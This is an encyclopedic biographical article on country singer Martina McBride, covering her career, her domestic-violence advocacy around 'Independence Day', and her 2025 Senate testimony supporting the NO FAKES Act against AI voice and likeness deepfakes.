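# Martina McBride: her country music career and how she came to testify on AI deepfakes

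## From a Kansas farm to the Grand Ole Opry: her career in country music

Martina McBride is an American country singer, born in 1966 and raised in Sharon, Kansas. She has recorded since 1992, released fourteen studio albums, and four times won the Country Music Association (CMA) award for Female Vocalist of the Year, one of the genre's main honours. On 21 May 2025 she asked a US Senate subcommittee to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give every person control over AI copies of their voice and likeness. She testified about deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or sound recordings, made or altered with AI, that show people doing or saying things they did not. For a singer, the most obvious danger is the voice clone, an AI imitation of a particular person's voice made from recordings of it. Senator Amy Klobuchar said at the hearing that a few seconds of audio are enough to clone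 a voice, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

### Kansas and Nashville

She grew up as Martina Schiff on a dairy and wheat farm in Sharon, a town of 200 people. Her father farmed and led a part-time country band, the Schiffters, and her mother ran the soundboard. She told the senators that she started singing at four. The Country Music Hall of Fame and Museum's *Martina McBride* recounts that she was on stage with the band by seven. In the Grand Ole Opry's *Martina McBride*, she recalls learning the songs of Ernest Tubb, Hank Williams and Conway Twitty with the band. After school she sang for hours along with records by Linda Ronstadt, Reba McEntire and Patsy Cline. In high school she released her first single, two covers of country songs, on her own label, Martina Records.

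Then she left country music for a few years and sang rock. The museum places her bands in Wichita, while the Opry says she fronted bands in Hutchinson, a smaller city nearby. She may well have worked in both. In 1987 she formed a group called Lotus and rented rehearsal space from a sound engineer, John McBride. They married the next year, and she took his surname as her stage name. A battle of the bands brought her back to country. She went home to sing in it with the Schiffters and decided afterwards to try Nashville. Some biographies date the move to 1989, but the museum puts it in January 1990 and the Opry also gives 1990, so the later date is safer.

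John McBride found work in Nashville as a concert sound engineer and in 1991 became production manager for Garth Brooks, who was becoming the biggest seller in country music. Martina sold T-shirts on the same tour. Brooks offered to let her open his shows if she first found a record deal, according to the news report *Martina McBride Sells Master Royalty Rights to Primary Wave* (2022).

She recorded a five-song demo. RCA Records had strict rules about submitting new material, so she put the tape in a bright purple package marked "REQUESTED MATERIAL" in large letters, although RCA hadn't requested it. The label's talent scouts listened to the tape, RCA signed her in 1991, and she got her place on Brooks's tour.

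### From traditional country to crossover hits

Her first album, *The Time Has Come*, came out in May 1992. It was traditional country with a good deal of honky-tonk, and critics liked it more than the public did. The title track reached no. 23 on the *Billboard* country singles chart, and the next two singles peaked at 43 and 44.

McBride broke through with her second album, *The Way That I Am* (1993). "My Baby Loves Me" reached no. 2 and "Life #9" reached no. 6, but "Independence Day", the song people now most associate with her, peaked at no. 12. The album had sold more than a million copies by May 1995. The title track of her third album, *Wild Angels*, became her first no. 1.

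Over the following years her records moved towards pop, and the change showed in her chart results. The country chart ranks country songs, the Hot 100 ranks songs of every genre, and the adult contemporary chart tracks songs played on stations that play softer pop.

| Single | Released | Country | Hot 100 | Adult contemporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My Baby Loves Me" | 1993 | 2 | – | – |
| "Wild Angels" | 1995 | 1 | – | – |
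| "A Broken Wing" | 1997 | 1 | 61 | – |
| "Wrong Again" | 1998 | 1 | 36 | – |
| "I Love You" | 1999 | 1 | 24 | 21 |
| "Blessed" | 2001 | 1 | 31 | – |
| "This One's for the Girls" | 2003 | 3 | 39 | 1 |

"I Love You" spent five weeks at the top of the country chart and reached no. 24 on the Hot 100, still her highest solo position there. Her best-selling studio album is *Evolution* (1997), which includes "A Broken Wing" and "Wrong Again."

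McBride says on the Opry's page that she is "known for more contemporary country music," but in 2005 she made *Timeless*, a set of country standards recorded with veteran Nashville session players, largely on vintage analogue equipment. It was the first album she produced alone. It sold more than 250,000 copies in its first week, her strongest start, which suggests that a large part of her audience would follow her to another style.

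McBride's voice matters more than it would if she were a singer-songwriter. She sang other people's songs for the first fifteen years of her recording career, and first co-wrote material for an album on *Waking Up Laughing* (2007), whose single "Anyway" reached no. 5. Before that, she sang on her records, chose the songs and did some of the production. The Recording Academy's *Martina McBride* page quotes her as saying, "I wouldn't record a song if I didn't love it."

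### Awards and the Opry

The CMA named her Female Vocalist of the Year in 1999, 2002, 2003 and 2004. The Country Music Hall of Fame and Museum displayed all four trophies in a Nashville exhibition about her, and its announcement (2021) lists them by year. Singers who lose the title seldom win it back, and in 2002 McBride became the first woman to do so since Loretta Lynn in 1972, according to Country Universe's *CMA Flashback* (2022). Her fourth win, reported in BMI's *CMA Awards Revere 'Live Like You Were Dying'* (2004), tied the record then held by Reba McEntire.

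The Academy of Country Music named her Top Female Vocalist every year from 2001 to 2003. It also gave her its Humanitarian Award for 2003, for work with abused women, according to the Academy of Country Music's *Martina McBride*, and its Cliffie Stone Icon Award in 2019, for her career. The Recording Academy lists 14 Grammy nominations for her and no wins. The first nomination was for "Independence Day" and the latest was for "I'm Gonna Love You Through It" at the 2012 ceremony.

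She has spoken most warmly about the Grand Ole Opry, the Nashville stage and radio show that performers join by invitation. She first sang there on 23 May 1992, less than two weeks after her debut album appeared and well before she had a hit. Loretta Lynn inducted her as a member on 30 November 1995, according to The Boot's *28 Years Ago* (2023). The Opry's biography of her gives only the year, but the Opry confirmed the day by marking the anniversary on 30 November 2022 in a post that Everything Nash (2022) reproduced.

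### How many albums, and how many number ones

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chaired the 2025 hearing, introduced McBride as a singer who had sold more than 23 million albums worldwide and had six number-one country singles. Other accounts credit her with 14 million albums sold in the United States and five country number ones, and the figures can be only partly checked.

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade body, certifies an album as gold at 500,000 units and platinum at a million. McBride's *Greatest Hits* (2001) is four times platinum, and *Evolution* is three times platinum. *White Christmas* and *Martina* are both double platinum. *The Way That I Am*, *Wild Angels*, *Emotion* and *Timeless* are platinum, and *Waking Up Laughing* is gold. These certifications total 15.5 million units, so the figure of 14 million is probably an older total. Her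 Canadian certifications add about 600,000.

The figure of 23 million comes from her publicity. It appears in an announcement of one of her business deals that Music Connection ran in 2022, and in Vanderbilt University's *Martina McBride*, a short biography worded much like Blackburn's introduction. Neither names a territory or gives a breakdown; the word "worldwide" comes from Blackburn's introduction. Her certifications support about 16 million. Certifications understate sales because they are awarded only at set thresholds, and several of her albums never reached gold. Still, seven million is a lot for uncertified and foreign sales to account for, since she has barely charted outside North America. The higher figure may be right, but nobody has shown how it was calculated.

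The Academy of Country Music lists five number ones by name: "Wild Angels", "A Broken Wing", "Wrong Again", "I Love You" and "Blessed". Primary Wave's *Martina McBride*, from the company that now owns part of her royalties, also lists five on the country chart and adds "This One's for the Girls" as a no. 1 on the adult contemporary chart. That song is very likely the sixth of the "six #1 hits" in the publicity text, which doesn't name a chart. Someone preparing the Senate introduction seems to have added the word "country". The other candidate is "Forever Country", a 2016 medley that topped the country chart, but McBride was one of thirty singers on it and her biographers do not usually count it as hers.

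### After RCA

McBride left RCA in November 2010, after ten studio albums, and has not stayed long with any label since. *Eleven* (2011) came out on Republic Nashville and included the No. 4 hit "I'm Gonna Love You Through It", a song about breast cancer. She released *Everlasting* (2014), an album of soul and R&B covers, on her own label, Vinyl Recordings. She joined Nash Icon in December 2014, as Nicholson reported in *Martina McBride Signs With Nash Icon Music* (2014).

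That label was an attempt to help established country singers get their new music on the radio. It signed well-known artists to record for the 26 stations that Cumulus, a broadcasting company, ran under the Nash Icon name. McBride described it in MusicRow's *Martina McBride on Building Brand with Nash Icon* (2015) as a chance to "have a place for our fans to hear our music". *Reckless* (2016) reached no. 2 on the country albums chart, but neither of its singles returned her to the country songs chart. *Everlasting* had topped the album chart two years before, also without a hit single. Her existing fans kept buying her albums, but radio stations had largely stopped playing her new songs. Her latest studio album is a Christmas record, *It's the Holiday Season*, which Broken Bow Records issued in 2018.

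In March 2022 she sold a large share of the income from these recordings to Primary Wave, an independent music publisher. Headlines called it a sale of her "master royalty rights". A master is the original recording of a performance, and its copyright is separate from the copyright in the song. Sony still owns the masters of her first ten albums, from *The Time Has Come* to *Shine* (2009), so for those albums Primary Wave bought a stake in McBride's right to royalties. For *Everlasting* and *It's the Holiday Season*, it bought the master copyrights, according to Cantrell's *Primary Wave Music Inks With Martina McBride* (2022). McBride kept 20% of her artist royalties across all twelve albums, according to *Martina McBride Sells Master Royalty Rights to Primary Wave*. The deal also gave her the use of the company's marketing, digital, licensing and branding staff.

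The published terms don't include McBride's name or likeness. This is some evidence that she kept those rights, because Primary Wave was buying such rights at the time and the trade press mentioned it when it did. *America, Rodgers Ride the Wave* (HITS Daily Double, 2022) reported that its purchase of the rock band America's catalogue a few weeks earlier included "certain name and likeness rights". However, the contract may contain terms that were not announced, and the branding services could have come with some permission to use her name in promotion. The copyright in a master covers only that recording, not the singer's voice, so a new performance by a machine that sounds like McBride would be a different recording. On the public evidence, then, she had sold much of the income from her old recordings by the time she came to the Senate in 2025, but not the right to decide who may imitate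 her.

By that time she was working more selectively. She had toured with Wynonna Judd in 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 she signed on as a judge for *Second Chance Stage*, a television talent competition. In November 2025, six months after the hearing, she talked to Country Now about slowing down and described saying no without over-explaining as "kind of a superpower". In May 2026 she pulled out of a concert for Freedom 250, an organisation behind celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary. She said the event had been presented to her as nonpartisan, which "turned out to be misleading". A column in The Alpena News, *America's story is resilience. Martina McBride has been singing it for years* (2026), singled her out among the artists who had cancelled performances for President Trump's Great American State Fair that June.

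## "Independence Day" and her work against domestic violence

McBride became associated with the fight against domestic violence through "Independence Day," which the Nashville songwriter Gretchen Peters wrote in the early 1990s and McBride sang on *The Way That I Am*. In the song, a daughter looks back on the summer she was eight. Her father drinks and hits her mother, and people in their small town gossip about it but do nothing. On the Fourth of July the girl walks to the fair to keep out of the way, and her mother burns the family home down. The girl ends up in a county home. She won't say whether her mother did right or wrong, only that it may have been the only way out. The title refers to both the national holiday and the day a woman gets free of her husband.

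### How Peters wrote it and McBride sang it

Peters first wrote the chorus, which mentions ringing freedom, white doves and a day of reckoning. In a 2007 interview, Ortega's *Gretchen Peters (Independence Day)*, she called it "just a series of images" without much narrative, and for a while she didn't know what the song was about. Once she thought of independence as something one woman might need, she wrote the verses quickly, except for the ending. The song took her 18 months, according to Everything Nash's *Martina McBride, 'Independence Day'*, because she kept looking for a way to make things turn out well. Peters imagines that the mother dies in the fire too, but she left that out of the lyrics, and listeners disagree about whether the mother survives.

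Gretchen Peters, who wrote "Independence Day", had no experience of violence at home. But her parents split up when she was eight, and she only later noticed that she had made the girl in the song the same age.

In Country Standard Time's *After hits for others, Peters strikes out on own* (1996), Peters remembered thinking that "Independence Day" was "a really great song that nobody would cut". McBride was the first artist to feel strongly about it, and she and her producer Paul Worley fought to get it onto the album and then released as a single.

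Mix's *Classic Tracks* reports that the band had the basic track by the second or third take, with McBride singing at full strength in their headphones although they needed only a guide vocal. The engineer Clarke Schleicher remembers that for final vocals, Worley usually had a singer give six or seven complete performances, then edited the best parts together. The singer took the result home to study before recording six or seven more. The vocal on the record therefore probably combines a dozen or so performances. Unlike a voice clone, it consists entirely of McBride's own singing, and she worked on each version herself.

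### What radio objected to

RCA released the single on 2 May 1994. When McBride heard that several stations wouldn't play it, she asked her promotion team for the music directors' names and phoned them. She persuaded some, but ten stations never played the song, and it peaked at no. 12.

According to Mix, the song should have reached no. 1, and O. J. Simpson may have ruined its chances. His former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and Ronald Goldman were murdered on 12 June, six weeks after the release. Some stations then found the song timely, while others banned it. McBride remembers asking why a station that covered the Simpson trial every day couldn't play a song about domestic violence. The trial didn't open until January 1995, months after the single had peaked, so she must have been thinking of the arrest and the hearings that summer.

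One programmer told McBride that the song didn't fit the station. Another said that if a daughter came into the room during the video, they would have to talk about it. McBride replied that this might not be a bad thing. The objections she recalls had nothing to do with Simpson, and the subject itself seems to have been the problem. Country Music Hall of Fame's *Gretchen Peters to Be Honored in the Museum Series Poets and Prophets* likewise attributes radio's early reluctance to how boldly the song deals with domestic violence. Ten refusals alone hardly explain a gap of eleven places, though, and stations that played the song without enthusiasm probably mattered as much.

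The video that worried the programmer won the CMA's Video of the Year award in 1994. It opens with the mother and daughter singing "Amazing Grace" in their backyard, with Peters providing the mother's singing voice. The crew burned down a real house for the video and had only one take. In 1995 the CMA named "Independence Day" Song of the Year, an award that goes to the songwriter. Peters and McBride each received a Grammy nomination for the song.

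### Letters, money and later songs

Women began sending McBride handwritten letters saying that "Independence Day" was their song. A few said they had heard it on the radio after years of beatings and left. McBride also told Houston Press about a woman who decided to leave a 14-year abusive relationship when the song came on in her car. Peters told Ortega that women come up to her after shows, try to stay composed and then cry, and that some have lost sisters to violent men.

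The claim that the song moved women to leave their abusers rests on these reports, not on a study. McBride estimates that thousands of fans have told her the song touched them, but far fewer are known to have left an abuser because of it. Women who heard it and stayed had less reason to write, and some who left may have been close to leaving anyway. Still, the accounts are specific, and a song could plausibly help someone act on a decision she had been putting off. One woman wrote to McBride that it had made her realise the abuse was not her fault.

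The response to "Independence Day" led McBride to do charity work. She became a spokeswoman for the National Domestic Violence Hotline, the National Network to End Domestic Violence, and an agency in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that helps victims. She also worked with loveisrespect, a helpline for teenagers in abusive relationships, on a programme called "My Time to Shine", which probably dates from around the time of her 2009 album *Shine*. She has talked about how teenage girls can mistake control for affection, for instance when a boyfriend doesn't want them to see their friends.

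Her longest commitment in these years was to the YWCA of Middle Tennessee, for which she began hosting an annual celebrity auction in 1995. The sixteenth auction, in 2010, raised more than $50,000 and brought the total to over $500,000, an average of a little over $30,000 a year.

In 2003 she received the Minnie Pearl Humanitarian Award and that year's humanitarian prize from the Academy of Country Music. Everything Nash also lists Covenant House's Beacon of Hope Award and the Music Business Association's 2015 Harry Chapin Memorial Humanitarian Award. By then she was also raising money for cancer charities. Some fans had asked to wear her name on their T-shirts at a breast cancer walk, and the group grew into a charity effort called Team Music Is Love. In 2016 she headlined concerts for Band Against Cancer, a campaign run by a hospital company's cancer institute and a record company.

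She went on singing about abuse. "A Broken Wing" (1997) is about a man who belittles his wife's dreams. One Sunday he goes up to the bedroom and finds only a note by an open window, and the song leaves it unclear whether she has run away or died. "Concrete Angel" (2002), which reached no. 5, is about a severely abused little girl whom nobody saves. Each song had different writers, but her voice linked them for the public. She later used "Independence Day" to make her case before the Senate.

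### The chorus without the verses

Listeners who trust McBride on domestic violence may be trusting that she is really the one singing, trusting the meaning Peters gave the song, or expecting McBride to act like someone who believes what she sings. Usually nobody needs to distinguish these kinds of trust, but the political use of "Independence Day" shows that they can be separated even when the recording is genuine.

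Sean Hannity, a conservative talk show host, began opening his radio programme with the song soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and kept it until 2014. He used the instrumental introduction and a chorus but left out the verses. Peters objected but couldn't stop him. According to her press release in Sing Out!'s *SINGER-SONGWRITER GRETCHEN TURNS THE TABLE* (2008), she quietly gave more to causes such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the liberal campaign group MoveOn.

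In October 2008, after the vice-presidential debate in St. Louis, Republicans played the song at a party to bring their candidate, Sarah Palin, on stage. Democracy Now!'s *Songwriter Protests Use of Country Hit* (2008) introduces the story as Palin's attempt to make it her campaign theme, and Sing Out! mentions rallies, but Peters described only the party. Two days after the debate, Peters announced that she would give the song's royalties for the election season to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, in Palin's name. She called it "beyond irony" to use a song about an abused woman for a candidate who would ban abortion even after rape.

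That complaint was partly political, and a Palin supporter could have answered that a song about a woman fighting back suited a woman running for office. But Peters also objected, more simply, that the campaign had ignored what the song was about. She told Democracy Now! that she knew she had no legal recourse. American venues and broadcasters generally play music under blanket licences, so they pay songwriters but don't need permission for each use. McBride had even less control over Hannity's use of the song, because AM and FM stations paid songwriters for airplay but not singers.

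In both cases the voice was McBride's and the words were Peters's, but without the verses the song lost its meaning. By Peters's account, she had the chorus before she had a story to go with it, which helps explain why the two were so easy to separate.

McBride herself had separated the chorus from the song's story of abuse before any politician did. On 12 September 2001, she led about 1,500 people in the Pledge of Allegiance at a vigil in Nashville and then sang the chorus, as MTV's *Martina McBride Leads Vigil For Victims Of Terrorism* reported. At Farm Aid on 29 September, small groups in the crowd waved flags at the line "Let the guilty pay". An Associated Press report, *Farm Aid Merges Two Causes, One Nation In Annual Benefit Concert* (2001), said events had turned a tale of spousal abuse into a patriotic anthem. In October, she opened a televised benefit in Nashville by singing only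 the chorus, unaccompanied. The reviewer in MTV's *Country Freedom Concert Gives New Meaning To Country Songs* heard it as a national vow and misquoted the line as the much more warlike "Make the guilty pay".

Whiskey Riff's *A Reminder That Martina McBride's "Independence Day" Isn't Actually About The Fourth* (2026) cites Farm Aid to argue that she embraced the patriotic reading and benefited from it. The two occasions when she sang only the chorus are better evidence. Those events were held to mourn and raise money, and backstage at the benefit she talked about grief and fear, not revenge. But she chose to sing at them, whereas nobody needed her agreement to play the record for Palin. She helped teach people to hear the chorus as a song about the country, and the habit has lasted. In May 2026, the Miami Herald's *1994 Hit Ranked Among 'Greatest Country Songs of All Time'* was still explaining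 that the song only seems like a patriotic anthem.

### The Freedom 250 withdrawal

On Wednesday 27 May, Freedom 250 announced that McBride would sing at its Great American State Fair, a 16-day festival on the National Mall in Washington. People objected online, and she withdrew in an Instagram post on Thursday afternoon.

TheWrap's *Martina McBride Drops Out of Trump's Freedom 250 Festival* calls Freedom 250 President Trump's nonprofit. Whiskey Riff calls it non-partisan but says Trump chose it to carry out his vision for the anniversary. It adds that America 250, a separate body appointed by Congress, had existed since 2016.

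Black (2026), in *Martina McBride Will No Longer Perform At Freedom 250 Concert*, gives most of McBride's statement. McBride wrote that she had asked "lots of questions" and been assured that the event was nonpartisan and would celebrate all 50 states. She had pictured a bigger version of the state fairs she had sung at for years. Then "things started changing", though she didn't say how.

Other performers gave similar accounts. The rapper Young MC wrote that nobody had told the artists about any political involvement, and the rock singer Bret Michaels complained that a celebration of the country had become something much more divisive. The organisers named Morris Day's band as a headliner, and he denied the same day that it was playing. At least five of the nine announced acts soon dropped out. This makes it likely that the organisers had given several artists the same assurances, but it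 doesn't prove that they meant to deceive anyone, and the artists made all these statements after the public criticism had begun. Freedom 250's representatives did not immediately respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

McBride told fans it upset her that people her music had moved might think she was "abandoning the meaning behind those songs". She wrote that she had spent her career as "a voice for those who have felt like they didn't have one". A singer with no record of advocacy would hardly have needed to defend a booking in those terms, but after McBride's three decades of it, some listeners judged whether she still meant the songs by where she chose to perform.

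Sheryl Crow and other musicians applauded McBride's decision. Many conservatives criticised it, and some found it odd that the singer of "Independence Day" would withdraw from a celebration of the country's birthday. Bonnie Jean Feldkamp, a columnist and fan, accepted McBride's explanation. *Martina McBride sings songs of resilience* describes how Feldkamp dug out an old signed photograph of the two of them, made a new playlist of McBride's songs and turned up the volume.

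## How she came to testify in May 2025

McBride joined late in a campaign that others in the music business had been running for two years. Her Senate testimony is her earliest known public statement on AI, and she doesn't seem to have said who first approached her about testifying. The public record shows who backed the bill, who announced her as a witness and who testified with her. The reasons she was chosen and agreed to testify are partly guesswork, though some of her later remarks help explain them.

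### Two years of imitations and bills

In 2023 somebody released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI vocals imitating Drake and The Weeknd, without either singer's involvement. It drew hundreds of thousands of streams. Senator Blackburn described the episode in *AI Could Endanger the Music Industry. Here's How Congress Can Protect Artists* (2025), an article her office published six days after the hearing. She also cited fake recordings from 2024 of Miley Cyrus singing two Beyoncé songs, which got more than a million views, and a gospel cover imitating Celine Dion's voice, which Dion warned her fans about in March 2025. Another example was a man in North Carolina who took $10 million in royalties with AI-generated songs. Blackburn didn't say that he had copied anyone's voice, so a law about voices might not have stopped him.

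McBride was not among Blackburn's examples. She told the senators about an impostor who had cheated one of her fans, but did not mention any fake recording of her singing.

Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Thom Tillis had been working on a federal law against AI deepfakes since 2023, when the NO FAKES Act first appeared as a discussion draft. They introduced it as a bill in 2024, but it did not pass. When they reintroduced it in April 2025, the Council for Innovation Promotion (2025), a group that campaigns for intellectual property rights, praised the move. Tennessee had already passed its own law, the ELVIS Act of 2024, which prohibits anyone from using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Blackburn, who represents the state, called it a first generation of the NO FAKES Act, although the Senate draft was slightly older. A state law does little against recordings that people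 can make and post from anywhere, and YouTube told the senators that it wanted one federal framework instead of a patchwork of state laws.

The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, had backed the bill since the first draft. It hosted the April announcement with the sponsors during its annual lobbying event in Washington. According to the Recording Academy (2025), leaders from the RIAA, the film studios' association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Warner Music Group and YouTube joined them. YouTube had negotiated over the text, and Coons credited its head of music policy with wanting to get "to yes". By the time McBride testified, the record companies and the largest video platform had already agreed on a bill. She was there to help get it passed and didn't ask for any changes.

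Musicians and actors had also signed a statement of support. An Associated Press report, reposted as The Yeshiva World's *Industry Leaders Urge Senate To Protect Against AI Deepfakes* (2025), puts their number at nearly 400, citing the Human Artistry Campaign, which advocates responsible uses of AI. Whiskey Riff's *Career Could Be Over Before It Even Begins* (2025) puts the exact figure at 393 and names Cardi B and the Dave Matthews Band among them. TheWrap's *Martina McBride Urges Congress to Protect Artists From 'Terrifying' AI Tech* says more than 400 people signed in March, before the bill was reintroduced. Mitch Glazier, the RIAA's chief executive, said at the hearing that they had "just signed", and he is probably right because he was closer to the campaign. The names ran in a print advertisement in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, on the day of the hearing, according to RIAA's *Country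 Music Icon Martina McBride Appears Before Senate* (2025). The RIAA wrote that McBride "joins" these artists, which could mean that she signed or only that she agreed with them.

### Randy Travis's new voice

The campaign never asked for a ban on voice cloning, and its favourite example of a good use came from country music. Randy Travis lost the ability to perform after a near-fatal stroke in 2013, as American Songwriter's *Martina McBride Issues Grave Warning About "Terrifying" AI Deepfake Scams* recounts. In 2024 he used AI to recreate his singing for his first new song in ten years. Both that song and "Heart on My Sleeve" used cloned voices, but Travis wanted his cloned.

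Blackburn praised Travis's return in the first minutes of the hearing, and Klobuchar called it a positive use of AI. He had come to Washington in April as one of the Recording Academy's honorees and met legislators to argue for protecting artists' voices. His support made it harder to dismiss the bill as motivated by fear of a new technology.

Travis's example also suited the record companies, which may want to license voices themselves. In *Statement of Mitch Glazier* (2025), Glazier looked forward to "legitimate licensing of these rights", provided the artist really consents. McBride likewise called AI "amazing" before she listed its abuses. But Travis is an easy case because he was alive and wanted the record made.

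### Who put her forward

The RIAA announced on 16 May, five days before the hearing, that McBride would testify. antiMusic's *Martina McBride To Testify Before Senate Subcommittee About No Fakes Act* (2025) credits its text to the RIAA. *Country Music Icon Martina McBride Joins RIAA Ceo Mitch Glazier To Testify* (Nachman, 2025) is a fuller version. The RIAA presented McBride and Glazier as a pair and mentioned the other three witnesses afterwards.

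In her written statement (*Statement of Martina McBride*, 2025), McBride thanked the senators for inviting her. Congressional staff often take suggestions from interested groups, so the invitation doesn't show who first suggested her.

The RIAA most likely arranged for her to testify. Apart from the announcement, the best evidence is the overlap between her statement and Glazier's. Both witnesses called the bill the perfect companion to a law Congress had just passed, credited Google and OpenAI for their support, and promised victims a remedy without going to court. Both also warned that a deepfake could breach her fans' trust. People who support the same bill will repeat some points, but this much overlap suggests that the two or their staff prepared together. Glazier's statement has nothing like her passage about "Independence Day."

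The RIAA had good reason to want an artist to testify, because a singer asking to keep control of her own voice gets more sympathy than a record label asking for new property rights. Glazier wrote that McBride could "speak firsthand to the value of one's voice". Klobuchar said at the hearing that celebrities' stories "are very important to getting this done".

Blackburn, a Tennessee senator, had a home-state interest in welcoming a Nashville singer. She opened with Tennessee's musicians, from Music Row in Nashville to Beale Street in Memphis, and said that "one of those artists" was in the room. The next day her office issued a release titled *Tennessee Artist Martina McBride Urges Congress to Pass Blackburn's NO FAKES Act* (2025), with a photograph of McBride beside three of the bill's authors. McBride is from Kansas, but she had worked in Nashville for 35 years by then.

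Many other Nashville singers would have met that need. McBride's work against domestic violence probably set her apart, because much of the hearing dealt with harm to women and girls rather than with music. Nobody involved has said publicly that this was why she testified.

She gave her own explanation five months later, at a conference in Nashville. "The thing that I'm most proud of in my career is my reputation," she said, according to Wide Open Country's *Martina McBride Fights Against "Dangerous" AI Deepfakes*, and she then talked about her fans' trust that she tells the truth. Her remarks explain why the subject matters to her, but not whether she sought out the campaign or was asked to join it.

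### The Spotify complaint of 2019

McBride had publicly criticised a technology company once before. In September 2019 she started a Spotify playlist to listen to while cooking and named it "Country Music". Every song the service suggested adding was by a man. She kept refreshing the suggestions and posting photographs of them on Instagram until a woman appeared. McBride told People magazine in an interview that the woman was Carrie Underwood, in 136th place (Kruh, 2019, *Martina McBride Stirs Battle with Spotify Over Gender Imbalance*). *Martina McBride calls out Spotify for women in country music appearing less* (FitzPatrick, 2019) reports that it took 14 refreshes. One of Spotify's Nashville executives met her for coffee, and the company later told People that her experience was unacceptable.

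In *Reflecting on Spotify's Recommender System*, Watson (2019) describes how her research project, SongData, repeated the test about two weeks later and got a similar result. The first song by a woman came 122nd. The researchers kept refreshing until the list started over, by which point Spotify had suggested 430 songs, 40 of them (about 9%) by women. Women performed on 16% of the songs on *Billboard*'s year-end country charts from 2014 to 2018, so the software seems to have favoured men even more than the charts did, at least for a playlist with that name.

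Watson wrote about this as a problem of artificial intelligence, but McBride considered Spotify a symptom of a fault in the whole country music industry, so the episode hardly counts as an early stand on AI. It does show that she was willing to complain in public without a trade body behind her, in posts she described as "a complete gut reaction".

She also gave similar reasons both times. "I'm not doing this for me," she told People, explaining that she was speaking up for young women who couldn't risk offending the people who control their careers. In 2025 she told the senators that after more than thirty years in the business, her own livelihood was not her first concern, but younger artists had to worry about theirs.

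### The afternoon of 21 May

The hearing was called "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: AI-Generated Deepfakes in 2025". Two other committee hearings were going on at the same time, so senators came and went. McBride testified first, on her own behalf, and Glazier followed on behalf of the record labels.

Christen Price came from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, whose lawyers represent survivors of abuse. She described how men use AI to put the faces of women and girls into pornography. One high school student was still trying to get all the images of herself removed two years later.

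Justin Brookman directed technology policy at Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation. Consumer Reports had examined six voice-cloning services to see how easily someone could make fake audio from a public recording, such as a YouTube clip. Four had no reasonable technical means of checking that the speaker had consented, and customers only had to tick a box saying they had consent. Someone cloning McBride's voice could have used recordings from three decades.

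The fifth witness was Suzana Carlos, head of music policy at YouTube, which supported a singer's right to refuse an AI clone. Senator Josh Hawley asked her how YouTube protected "people like Ms. McBride" if it passed their uploads to Google to train AI. Carlos would say only that YouTube shared data in accordance with its agreements, and could not tell him what say singers had over training.

The RIAA counted all the witnesses as supporters of the bill, but Brookman never mentions it in Lima-Strong's transcript. He asked for more staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud, and for stricter duties on companies that make cloning tools.

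President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act two days earlier, on Monday 19 May. The law covers intimate images published without consent, whether real or made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours after being notified to remove them. Klobuchar, who wrote it with the Republican senator Ted Cruz, said the House had been slow to take it up until the first lady helped. Glazier called the law "an incredible model" and told Klobuchar that Congress had only a short time to extend the same approach to other deepfakes.

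The matter became more urgent because House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Klobuchar warned that the ban would block laws like the ELVIS Act. Blackburn answered that Congress could not call for such a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace the state ones. If the ban had come first, Tennessee's singers could have lost their state protection with nothing to replace it. Price and Brookman also opposed the ban. McBride didn't mention it, although it threatened the law that most directly protected her. The House passed the ban the day after the hearing.

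### What she has said since

McBride returned to the subject in October 2025 at the CNBC AI Summit in Nashville, where she talked about her reputation. XTU's *Martina McBride Speaks Up About How AI and Deepfakes Can Be Damaging* (2025) pairs her with the RIAA's Morna Willens in a heading, so McBride was probably still working with the RIAA.

She repeated her fear that someone could make her appear to belittle domestic violence, but spent more time on the risk to new artists. Fans find a young singer through what that singer stands for, she argued, so a convincing fake could end a career "before it even begins". This worry is reasonable, because people who know McBride's songs would doubt a recording in which she excused a violent husband, while listeners have little to compare with a fake of a singer they first heard last week. She also said that a fan who had lost a house to an impostor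 might be angry enough to make her unsafe on stage.

McBride said that people would eventually be unable to tell her own words from words that someone had put in her mouth. Whiskey Riff, American Songwriter and Wide Open Country each quote that remark slightly differently, but the differences are harmless and can be checked against a recording of the event. She was worried about a time when the recording itself might be fake, and asked, "In 100 years, will we be able to tell which is which?"

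Those are her latest known remarks on AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a new version of the bill in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). *First Amendment Concerns Delay Radio's AI Deepfake Shield* (Coats, 2026) reported that the bill had stalled by October after an objection from Cruz, whom McBride had thanked by name at the hearing for his work on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. She doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the committee's vote or the delay.

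## What she asked the Senate for, and the objections

McBride asked the senators to pass the NO FAKES Act so that people could refuse AI copies of their voices and faces and get unauthorised ones taken down. Her written statement and her answers at the hearing rest on four claims:

1. AI is valuable, but it lets people copy someone's voice without asking.
2. A copied voice can betray listeners who trust the real singer.
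3. Victims need a way to have a copy removed without going to court.
4. The NO FAKES Act would provide one and leave news, parody and criticism alone.

McBride testified about the 2025 version of the bill, S. 1367. The current version, S. 4591, is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). It keeps the main parts that witnesses described at her hearing: a right to refuse, removal on request, exceptions for free speech and limits on licensing contracts.

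### Trust and consent

McBride asked the senators to imagine an AI copy of her voice "in songs that belittle or justify abuse". Some fans had told her that "Independence Day" made them realise they needed to leave an abuser, so such a song could hurt them as well as her. A singer might therefore want protection even from a fake that costs her no sales. McBride didn't claim that anyone had made such a recording.

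When Senator Blackburn asked about livelihoods, McBride agreed that fakes threatened the incomes of backup singers, voiceover actors and authors as well as musicians. But she was more concerned about her integrity than her own income. She said someone could make her appear to endorse a harmful product, or create a song or statement in her voice "far into the future after I'm gone". She also raised concerns about younger singers' careers and performers' safety, which she repeated in Nashville that October.

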